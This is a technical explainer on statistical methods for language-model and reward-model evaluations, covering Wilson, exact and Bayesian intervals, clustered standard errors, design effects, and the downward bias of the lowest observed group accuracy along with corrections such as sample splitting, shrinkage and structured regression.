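Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the unlimited supply from which the test pairs are drawn a super-population. Someone who cares only about those 46 pairs has no sampling error to account for. If ties earn half a point, some scores are fractional, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Miller notes that the binomial formula tends to overstate the error for such scores.

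### Four intervals for 32 correct out of 46

A method for calculating 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated evaluations. The share of intervals that do is the method's coverage. The reward model ArmoRM got 32 of the 46 pairs in RewardBench's Manual subset right, or 69.6%. There are four common ways to calculate an interval for that accuracy.

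The normal interval is $\hat{A} \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, which here is 69.6% ± 13.3 points. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent results is approximately normal.

The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error at each possible true accuracy instead of at the observed one. It contains every $A$ for which

$$|\hat{A} - A| \le z\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

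Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $A$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{A} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{A}(1-\hat{A})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

For 32 out of 46, this is $(0.737 \pm 0.139)/1.084$, or 55.2% to 80.9%. If the true accuracy were 55.2%, the standard error would be 7.3 points, and the observed 69.6% would be 1.96 standard errors above it. If the true accuracy were 80.9%, the standard error would be 5.8 points. The normal interval uses a standard error of 6.8 points in both directions, so both its ends are too high.

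The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the true accuracy at which the probability of getting 32 or more pairs right would be 2.5%. Its upper end is the true accuracy at which the probability of getting 32 or fewer right would be 2.5%. Coverage is never below 95% but is often higher, so the interval is often wider than necessary.

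The Bayesian interval needs a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believes before seeing the results. A uniform prior treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, $k$ correct pairs out of $n$ give a Beta$(k+1,\,n-k+1)$ distribution for the true accuracy, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being inside the interval. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

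| Method | 32 correct of 46 | 28 correct of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56.3% to 82.9% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 55.2% to 80.9% | 87.9% to 100% |
| Exact | 54.2% to 82.3% | 87.7% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 55.1% to 80.9% | 88.1% to 99.9% |

The four methods roughly agree that ArmoRM's true accuracy on such pairs could be anywhere from a little better than chance to about 80%. They disagree about a model that gets all 28 pairs of RewardBench's smallest subset right. The normal interval then has zero width, which wrongly implies that 28 correct pairs prove the model never makes a mistake.

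### Coverage in small evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and simulated 200 evaluations for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the observed results many times, also contained it too rarely. The exact interval was too wide, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size.

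The simulations favored the Bayesian interval because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though this problem shrank fairly quickly with more data.

The uniform distribution also includes many accuracies near 0% and 100%, where the normal interval is least reliable. With 46 pairs and a true accuracy of 95%, the interval's coverage is about 90%, mainly because the model has a 9% chance of getting every pair right, which gives the interval zero width. With a true accuracy of 70%, coverage is about 94%. A reward model's worst group is usually in this middle range, so the choice between the normal and Wilson intervals rarely changes the conclusion. The Wilson interval is still the better default because it is just as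 easy to compute and also works for the model's strong groups.

Miller had recommended the normal interval for language model evaluations in general. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions but deliberately don't name a size at which it becomes safe. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also warns against bootstrap intervals. His software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. He found that one Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same items deteriorates beyond about 125 items, but that finding doesn't concern the interval for a single group.

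### When pairs are not independent

All four intervals assume independent pairs, and preference benchmarks often break this assumption. RM-Bench, for example, has nine comparisons per prompt, and a model that misinterprets the prompt may get all nine wrong. Splitting a best-of-four item into three pairs can cause the same problem, because all three contain the same correct response. If the model scores that response too low, it can get all three wrong. Splitting the 160 instruction-following items of RewardBench 2 this way would produce 480 pairs but only 160 correct responses.

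Statisticians call a set of related items a cluster. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which counts the clusters as independent but not the items within them. Let $s_{i,c}$ be the score on item $i$ of cluster $c$ and $\bar{s}$ the mean score. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})} .$$

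Each product in the sum is positive if the model got both items right or both wrong. If results within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the usual standard error remains. For items that are right or wrong, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (k_c - n_c\bar{s})^2} ,$$

where $k_c$ is the number of correct items among the $n_c$ in cluster $c$.

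Suppose a group has 129 prompts with three comparisons each, like the hard chat comparisons in RM-Bench if the smaller of its two published counts is right. A reward model gets all three right for 88 prompts, two for 20, one for 10 and none for 11. Its accuracy is 314 out of 387, or 81.1%. The usual standard error is 2.0 percentage points, and the standard error clustered by prompt is 2.8.

Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same maths questions in ten languages. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

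| Test | Questions | Clusters | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

Results are also clustered when a generative reward model, which writes out its verdict, is asked about the same pair several times. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers but adds no new pairs. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance of the mean score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number reduces it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are, just to get a smaller error, because that changes the model's behaviour and can make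 its results vary more from question to question.

### The design effect

The clustered standard error requires the results, but planning a test set requires a forecast. Suppose every cluster has $m$ items and the scores of any two items in a cluster have correlation $\rho$. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one score, the total for a cluster has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho] .$$

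The factor in brackets is the design effect, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance of the mean. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size. For 129 prompts with three comparisons each and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 2, so the 387 comparisons give the same precision as about 194 independent ones. If $\rho$ were 1, they would give the same precision as only 129. The results in the example above imply a $\rho$ of 0.49.

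Adding comparisons to the same prompts has limited value. With nine per prompt and the same $\rho$, the 1,161 comparisons would be equivalent to 232 independent ones. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of prompts divided by $\rho$, which is 258 here, however many comparisons the designer adds. Doubling the number of prompts instead, with three comparisons each, would raise the effective sample size to 387.

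The Wilson interval assumes independent items, as Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci*. A simple adjustment is to replace $n$ with the effective sample size. In the example, where $n = 387$, this widens the interval from 76.9%–84.7% to 75.1%–86.0%. Another approach, available in Chandrahas's software, is a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters.

Both the clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap need a reasonable number of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals with clustered standard errors still had the wrong coverage in small evaluations. The only method that came close to the intended coverage at every size was a Bayesian one that gave each cluster its own accuracy. It works as follows:

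1. Draw 10,000 random combinations of an overall accuracy and a degree of clustering from the prior.
2. Weight each combination by how probable it makes the observed number of correct items in every cluster.
3. Resample the overall accuracies according to these weights, and take the middle 95%.

The simulations assumed strong clustering. The distribution that Bowyer and colleagues used implies a median $\rho$ of about 0.59. The clustered normal interval would probably work better for a group with weaker dependence.

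### Counting sources

Prompts can be related too, for instance when they come from the same exam or software project. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether evaluators can predict how much this reduces precision before they run an evaluation. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its school maths templates. Accuracy on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary binomial interval was about equally wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

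Pilot data from 15 other questions gave a $\rho$ of 0.74. From this, the design effect predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would make the standard deviation 2.77 times as large. On held-out data, it was 3.52 times as large. Most of the discrepancy arose because the comparison sample used a large part of a limited pool of templates, which makes repeated samples more alike. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

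Resampling whole sources worked badly when there were few of them. With ten templates, its nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories, coverage was 53% when all 40 tasks came from two repositories and zero when they came from one. A single source contains no information about how much sources differ. Qiu therefore took $\rho$ from the pilot data and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage on the concentrated samples to between 93% and 98%.

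On SWE-bench, published results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one. A benchmark designer could try the same with reward models by estimating $\rho$ from a few existing models' results on individual pairs. That estimate would describe a typical model, but individual models may differ from it. Across the SWE-bench systems, $\rho$ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073.

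Qiu also shows that a high $\rho$ may not come from shared sources. When he treated each combination of subject and difficulty in a maths test as a cluster, $\rho$ was 0.40, but the extra variance disappeared once every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. If a law group always contains the same proportions of contract and criminal law, differences between the two topics should not count towards its design effect.

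### Are the usual errors 40 to 60% too small?

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, writes that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. He credits this figure to Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. But Messing's claim covers only the demonstrations in his paper, which involve safety ratings, multiple-choice questions, chatbot comparisons and ratings of political favouritism. He did not measure the error in a representative sample of evaluations.

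The missing error in Messing's paper doesn't come from clustered test items either. It comes mainly from the choice of AI judge and the wording of the judge's instructions. Another judge or another wording would have given a different score, and adding more items does nothing to reduce that variation. In simplified form, if $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ are the variances due to items, wordings and judges, the variance of a score based on $n$ items, $V$ wordings and $J$ judges is

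$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J} .$$

The usual standard error includes only the first term. In a simulation based on 4,676 chatbot comparisons, Messing found that nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one wording had close to 95% coverage with 100 comparisons but only 79% with 2,000. Coverage fell because the extra comparisons narrowed the intervals around a value specific to that judge and wording.

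Raising the usual standard error by a fixed percentage can't correct for this, because the shortfall depends on the number of pairs. Suppose accuracy is 80% and varies across judges with a standard deviation of 3 points. The usual standard error is then 27% too small with 160 pairs and 71% too small with 2,000.

Most of this doesn't apply to an ordinary reward model tested on human preferences, because the model takes no instructions and always gives the same response the same score. It does apply if the reward model is itself a prompted judge or if an AI judge supplied the labels. The evaluator can then repeat the measurement with several judges or wordings and report the spread. Messing points out that averaging over judges won't remove a bias they all share.

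### How many pairs a group needs

Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the desired margin $h$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of independent pairs:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,A(1-A)}{h^2} .$$

| Expected accuracy | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 |

Someone with no idea of the accuracy can use the first row, which is the worst case. The smallest numbers are rough because they rely on the normal approximation. For clustered pairs, the planner multiplies the number of comparisons by the design effect. With three comparisons per prompt and $\rho = 0.5$, a margin of 5 points at 80% accuracy requires 492 comparisons from 164 prompts.

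Few reward model benchmarks have groups this large. Personalized RewardBench is an exception, and it has only one query per user, so no user contributes several related pairs. Ma and colleagues list its results without error bars. The best model scored 72.4% on the 767 pairs about arts and entertainment, which gives a Wilson interval of 69.1% to 75.4%.

Even when the margin of error is narrow, the decision may be unclear. Suppose a developer will use a reward model only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the group's accuracy is above 75%, and the true accuracy is 80%. With 246 pairs, the model would pass in about 44% of evaluations. It would need about 560 pairs to pass in 80% of evaluations. Miller gives a similar formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models.

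### Extra pairs for small groups

If the test set has the same mix of topics as ordinary use, rare topics get few pairs. The designer can instead give every group the same number of pairs. In the invented test set from the first section, law had 50 of the 1,000 pairs. The table shows the standard errors (in points) for the original mix and for 250 pairs per group, calculated from the observed accuracies.

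| | Original mix | 250 pairs each |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Coding | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Safety | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Law | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Average, with original weights | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Equal groups more than halve the error for law and barely affect the others. The cost is that the plain average over pairs no longer describes ordinary use. It would equal the average over groups, 80.8% instead of 89.7%. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each group's accuracy by its share $w_g$ of ordinary use, as the creators of the Waterbirds dataset did for their test set:

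$$\hat{A}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g w_g \hat{A}_g, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_g w_g^2\,\frac{\hat{A}_g(1-\hat{A}_g)}{n_g}} .$$

Skipping this step can bias the estimate. When Qiu drew SWE-bench repositories with equal probability regardless of size, the plain mean was 3 to 4 points too low. Reweighting by task difficulty removed most of the bias and reduced the standard deviation.

The extra pairs should come from new prompts and, if possible, new sources. Rewording the fifty law questions five times each would produce 250 new pairs but little new information. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question in two of his tests and analyzed the resulting 180 items as 30 independent ones. If there are too few new law questions to reach the planned number, the group's interval will remain wide, and the evaluator should publish that interval next to the score.

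## Why the lowest observed accuracy is too low

The observed accuracy of a group chosen in advance is right on average, even if the group is small, but the lowest of several observed accuracies is too low on average. A group usually comes last partly because the reward model is weak on it and partly because the test happened to include pairs that the model gets wrong. Picking the lowest score also selects for that bad luck, which is a form of selection bias.

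### The proof

Take any group $g$. In every possible test set, the observed minimum is at most $\hat{A}_g$, because $\hat{A}_g$ is one of the scores that the minimum is taken over. The average of $\hat{A}_g$ over all possible test sets is $A_g$, so the average observed minimum is at most $A_g$. This is true of every group, including the one with the lowest true accuracy. The group that scores lowest, $\hat{g}$, is also one of the groups, so its true accuracy can't be below the true minimum. Together,

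$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat{A}_g\big] \;\le\; \min_g A_g \;\le\; A_{\hat{g}} .$$

The proof assumes only that each group's score is right on average, so it also covers overlapping groups, groups of different sizes and several comparisons per prompt. The result holds only on average over repeated evaluations. In a single evaluation, the observed minimum can be above the true minimum if the model happens to score above its true accuracy in every weak group.

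Noise lowers the minimum on average. Suppose two groups both have a true accuracy of 80%, and each independently scores either 76% or 84% with equal probability. The minimum is 84% only if both groups score high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 76%, so it averages 78%. With six such groups, the minimum is 84% in only one case out of 64, and it averages 76.1%.

### How the bias depends on the number of groups

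If $K$ groups have the same true accuracy $A$ and the same number of independent pairs, the lowest observed accuracy will on average be about $A - c_K\,\mathrm{SE}$, where $\mathrm{SE}$ is the binomial standard error of one group's accuracy and $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal draws. With 100 pairs per group and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points.

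| Groups | $c_K$ | Expected minimum, 100 pairs each | Expected minimum, 400 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 77.7% | 78.9% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 74.9% | 77.5% |
| 23 | 1.93 | 72.3% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 70.0% | 75.0% |

RewardBench 2 has six domains and RewardBench has 23 subsets. If each group had 100 pairs, a reward model that was equally accurate on every group would have a lowest observed accuracy of about 75% across six groups and about 72% across 23. The normal approximation slightly understates the bias, because when the true accuracy is above 50%, the distribution of observed accuracy has a longer tail below it than above it.

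Using more groups usually makes each group smaller, which increases the bias further. If the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench formed four equal groups, the expected minimum for this model would be 78.5%. With 23 equal groups it would be 73.2%, but the five-point drop would not reflect any weakness in the model.

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, provide a real case in which the groups should be equal. They studied image classifiers that output a set of possible labels, and set a separate threshold for each of four groups so that the set would contain the right label about 90% of the time in every group. The mean over the groups was 90.2%, but the lowest group was 1.8 to 4.5 points below the mean, about the gap expected from chance alone.

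Random groups can also show how much of a result comes from noise. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) tested whether 22 automatically optimised prompts improved a language model's worst-group accuracy at recognising contradictions between sentences in MultiNLI. With all the examples in one group, 17 prompts were significantly better than the original. With the same examples divided into ten random groups, the average size of the differences stayed the same, but none of the gains was significant. An evaluator can run a similar check on a reward model by shuffling the group labels among the pairs many times and recording the lowest group accuracy each time. The average of these minima is roughly the minimum to expect if the model were equally accurate in every group.

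*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a set of image benchmarks with many combinations of object and style, proposes averaging the three lowest group accuracies because the minimum is so sensitive to the number of groups. Averaging makes the estimate more stable but removes little of the bias. If 23 groups of 100 pairs each had the same true accuracy, the mean of the lowest three would still be about six points too low, compared with almost eight for the minimum.

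### Small groups and chance

When groups differ in size, the smallest ones are the most likely to come last by chance. Suppose five groups have 400 pairs each and a sixth has 50, and the true accuracy is 80% in all of them. The small group comes last in about 34% of evaluations, compared with 17% if all six groups were the same size. It also comes first in about 36%, because its observed accuracy varies nearly three times as much as that of the others. Even if its true accuracy were 84%, the highest of the six, it would still come last in about 12% of evaluations.

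Small groups are often minorities, so evaluation is least precise for the people most at risk from a bad model. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation* (van Breugel, Imrie et al., 2023) points this out and proposes adding synthetic test data for such groups.

### When one group is clearly worse

The bias is largest when the reward model is equally accurate on every group, because chance then decides which group comes last. It almost disappears when the model is so much less accurate on one group that this group nearly always comes last. The table shows this for six groups of 100 pairs each, with a true accuracy of 80% on five of the groups.

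| True accuracy of the sixth group | Expected observed minimum | Bias | Chance that the sixth group scores lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74.9% | −5.1 | 17% |
| 78% | 74.4% | −3.6 | 30% |
| 75% | 73.1% | −1.9 | 53% |
| 70% | 69.6% | −0.4 | 84% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 0.0 | over 99% |

For this reason, adding five points to every minimum over six groups would be a poor correction. It would be about right for the model in the first row but would raise the score of the model in the last row to 65%.

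Marchenko and Somov found the same pattern on three classification tests. They resampled the test examples 4,000 times and recorded how often the worst group stayed worst and how far resampling lowered the minimum. The figures are medians over the prompts they compared.

| Test | Groups | Worst group stays worst | Downward bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 8 identities | 47% | 1.31 |
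| MultiNLI (contradictions) | 10 genres | 91% | 0.12 |
| Multilingual toxicity | 6 languages | 93% | 0.06 |

The groups within each test were the same size, so small groups can't explain the difference. MultiNLI had more groups than CivilComments but only a tenth of the bias, because the same genre had the lowest accuracy for every prompt.

Resampling can underestimate the bias when the true accuracies are close together. It starts from the observed scores, which noise has spread apart, so the lowest group looks more distinct than it is. If all the groups have the same true accuracy and the same size, the resampling estimate is only about 41% of the true bias on average. The true bias on CivilComments may therefore be larger than 1.31 points.

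*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) describes the equivalent problem for the highest of several estimates, known as the winner's curse. In its simulations, ordinary 90% confidence intervals contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time when there were no real differences between the candidates, but 89% of the time when the differences were large. The paper explains that when the differences are large, the same candidate nearly always wins, so the data hardly influence the choice.

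### Measures of disparity between groups

Noise also distorts summaries of group scores other than the minimum. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six measures of how unequally a model performs across groups. In the formulas, $\bar{A}$ is the mean of the $K$ group scores, and $\alpha$ is a constant other than 0 or 1.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Max–min difference | $\max_g \hat{A}_g - \min_g \hat{A}_g$ |
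| Max–min ratio | $\max_g \hat{A}_g \,/\, \min_g \hat{A}_g$ |
| Largest deviation | $\max_g \lvert \hat{A}_g - \bar{A} \rvert$ |
| Mean absolute deviation | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_g \lvert \hat{A}_g - \bar{A} \rvert$ |
| Variance | $\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_g (\hat{A}_g - \bar{A})^2$ |
| Generalised entropy index | $\frac{1}{K\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_g \big[(\hat{A}_g/\bar{A})^{\alpha} - 1\big]$ |

Fairness researchers or software packages already used five of these. Lum and colleagues added the variance because its bias has an exact formula.

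All six measures make groups look more unequal than they are. The mean absolute deviation does this because an absolute value turns errors in both directions into positive differences. Two groups with identical true accuracies will rarely get identical scores, and the difference counts as positive whichever group scores higher. Formally, this is Jensen's inequality for a convex function: $\mathbb{E}\lvert \hat{A}_g - \bar{A}\rvert \ge \lvert \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}_g - \bar{A}]\rvert$. The same argument applies to the largest deviation.

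Lum and colleagues tested all six by simulating 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups. They spaced the groups' true accuracies evenly between a lower limit and 90%, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Every measure was too high, and the bias grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer people. This happened even when the true accuracy was 90% in every group. A model could therefore appear to treat speakers of 40 languages less equally than people in 15 age bands, even if the true disparities were the same.

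The max–min difference and ratio depend on the minimum, though none of the six measures is the minimum itself. The difference is too large on average because the lowest score is too low on average, as proved above, and the highest is too high, by the same argument in reverse. The paper's other results concern the variance across groups and do not provide a corrected minimum.

### Correcting the variance

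Suppose the scores of different groups are independent, and let $\sigma_g$ be the standard error of group $g$'s score. The expected variance of the observed scores is then the variance of the true accuracies plus the average sampling variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A})\big] = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \sigma_g^2 .$$

If 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%, the second term is $0.8 \times 0.2/50 = 0.0032$. The observed accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points even though the true ones don't differ. The corrected estimator subtracts an estimate of the second term and replaces any negative result with zero. Lum and colleagues trace this estimator to work by Cochran in 1954. In their simulations, the corrected estimates were centred on the true variance.

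Bootstrapping this estimator went wrong, however. The resampled scores contain the noise of the original test and then the noise of the resampling. For a group of $n_g$ people, their sampling variance is

$$\frac{2A_g(1-A_g)}{n_g} - \frac{A_g(1-A_g)}{n_g^2},$$

which is nearly twice the usual $A_g(1-A_g)/n_g$. The corrected estimator subtracts only the usual amount, so about half the noise remains. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the full amount from each bootstrap sample.

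They tested all three versions on 5,000 people in 100 groups. Either every group had 50 people, or group sizes ranged from 10 to 90. True accuracy was either 80% in every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90% across groups. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

| Group sizes | True accuracies | Uncorrected | Corrected | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
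| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. The Adult Income dataset contains records for 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest, where it was 87.3% accurate. They compared its results across five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations. Some groups were tiny, such as people over 85, who made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

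For the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the classifier identified, the uncorrected intervals suggested a clear disparity by both race and age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data were compatible with no disparity. This rate counts only the high earners in each group, which makes small groups even smaller. There may still be a disparity that the test was too small to detect.

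The corrected variance estimates how much the groups' true accuracies differ. For example, ArmoRM's scores on the six subsets of Chat Hard have a standard deviation of 11.0 points, and subtracting the average sampling variance reduces it to 9.6. Most of the differences between the subsets are therefore probably real.

### Scoring the group on fresh pairs

The simplest way to remove the downward bias in the lowest score is to split each group's pairs randomly into two halves, find the lowest-scoring group on one half, and report that group's accuracy on the other. Chance errors in the first half don't affect the second, so the reported figure is an unbiased estimate of the chosen group's true accuracy. All comparisons based on the same prompt have to go into the same half, or some of the chance error will carry over.

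However, the chosen group may not be the worst one. Suppose again that six groups have 100 pairs each, one with a true accuracy of 75% and five with 80%. If we pick the group using 50 pairs from each, the 75% group has the lowest accuracy only about 41% of the time, so the accuracy reported on the other 50 averages 77.9%. The lowest accuracy observed using all 100 pairs per group averages 73.1%. Splitting therefore replaces an estimate that averages 1.9 points below the true minimum with one that averages 2.9 points above it. The split estimate measures the model's accuracy on the group we picked and should not be presented as the true minimum.

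Splitting also makes the estimate less precise, because halving the number of pairs raises the standard error by about 41%. The evaluator can swap the halves and average the two results, but if they choose a different group each time, the average doesn't describe either group. Neufeld and colleagues note that splitting works for any method of choosing, even an informal look at the results, but discards any information about the chosen group that remains in the first half after the choice. Splitting is impossible when each candidate has only one observation, as with the individual users in Personalized RewardBench.

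### Shrinking scores toward a common mean

Shrinkage uses all the pairs and moves each group's score toward the mean of the groups. It moves small groups furthest because their scores are the noisiest. The usual justification is a two-level model in which the true accuracies are normally distributed around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and each observed accuracy is normally distributed around the true one with standard error $\sigma_g$. The best estimate of a group's true accuracy is then

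$$\tilde{A}_g = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}\,(\hat{A}_g - \mu) .$$

Suppose a reward model has an observed accuracy of 65% on a group of 46 pairs, while its group accuracies in general are centred on 80% with a true spread of $\tau = 0.03$. The sampling variance is $0.65 \times 0.35/46 = 0.0049$, and $\tau^2$ is 0.0009. The fraction in the formula is therefore about 0.154, and the estimate is

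$$0.80 + 0.154 \times (0.65 - 0.80) = 0.777,$$

or about 78%. Shrinkage here has the same effect as adding about 250 imaginary pairs with an accuracy of 80% to the 46 real ones. With 460 real pairs at 65%, the estimate would be 70%, and with 4,600 it would be 66%.

The estimate also depends on how the evaluator calculates the standard error. If the evaluator calculates it from the common mean of 80%, which is less affected by chance in the group's own results, the estimate is 77%. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong et al., 2024) pools all the groups to estimate the variance of a single result, then divides that variance by the size of each group.

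In practice, $\mu$ and $\tau$ also have to come from the data. The empirical Bayes method estimates $\tau^2$ in much the same way as the corrected variance, by subtracting the expected noise from the observed spread. The older James–Stein estimator multiplies every group's distance from the mean by the same factor. In the version Herlihy and colleagues use, that factor is

$$1 - \frac{(K-3)\,\hat{\sigma}^2}{\sum_g n_g(\hat{A}_g - \hat{\mu}_0)^2},$$

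or zero if this is negative, where $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the variance of a single result and $\hat{\mu}_0$ is the average over all pairs. Because every group has the same factor, James–Stein never changes which group comes last. Empirical Bayes can, if the groups differ in size.

For example, among ArmoRM's Chat Hard subsets, GPTOut had the lowest accuracy, 66.0% on 47 pairs, followed by Neighbor with 67.9% on 134. Shrinking the scores toward the six-subset mean of 76.7%, using the corrected spread of 9.6 points, raises GPTOut to 69.6% and Neighbor to 69.2%. Neighbor now has the lowest estimate, but the difference is far too small to tell which subset is worse. Six subsets are also very few for estimating a mean and a spread.

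If the two-level model is right, it doesn't matter that the evaluator picked the group for its low score, because the estimate already takes every score into account, including which group came last. But the lowest shrunken score still tends to be higher than the true minimum because, like the split-sample score, it estimates the accuracy of a particular group. For given data, the expected value of the smallest true accuracy is at most the smallest of the expected true accuracies.

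### Regression across attributes

It makes little sense to pull a group's score toward a common mean when there is good reason to expect the group to be hard, as with an adversarial subset, because the mean includes easy questions. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues instead predicts each group's score from its attributes. They developed it for groups defined by combinations of attributes, which quickly become tiny as attributes are added. In one of their test sets of 5,000 patients, 2,689 were women, 620 were women aged 80 or over, and only six were Hispanic women of that age.

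The model predicts the true accuracy of group $g$ as $\theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi_g$. The features $\phi_g$ include an indicator for each attribute value, such as "female" or "Hispanic", and one for each complete combination. They can also include explanatory features, such as a group's average number of hospital visits. The method chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_g \frac{1}{\sigma_g^2}\big(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi_g - \hat{A}_g\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lvert\theta_j\rvert .$$

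The first term measures how well the predictions fit the observed scores and gives precise scores more weight. The second is a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero. With $\lambda = 0$, the predictions reproduce the observed scores, because every combination has its own coefficient. With a very large $\lambda$, every group gets the same prediction. Herlihy and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

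For a reward model, the attributes might be topic and difficulty. Suppose accuracy averages 80% but is 12 points lower on hard pairs and 8 points lower on law pairs. If these effects add up, the model should get about 60% on hard law pairs. If it scored 52% on 25 such pairs, the estimate would then move from 52% toward 60% instead of 80%.

Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicted whether diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the full population, so they knew the true values, and drew 20 test sets of 5,000. Race, age and gender made 32 groups, almost half with fewer than 25 patients. They estimated six measures, including accuracy. Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes all had much smaller average errors than the observed scores, especially in groups of up to 25 patients. Structured regression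 tended to be best for those small groups, and empirical Bayes was marginally better for larger ones. The differences between the three were small enough that Herlihy and colleagues recommend choosing by convenience. They argue for regression because it can use explanatory features and has established methods for confidence intervals.

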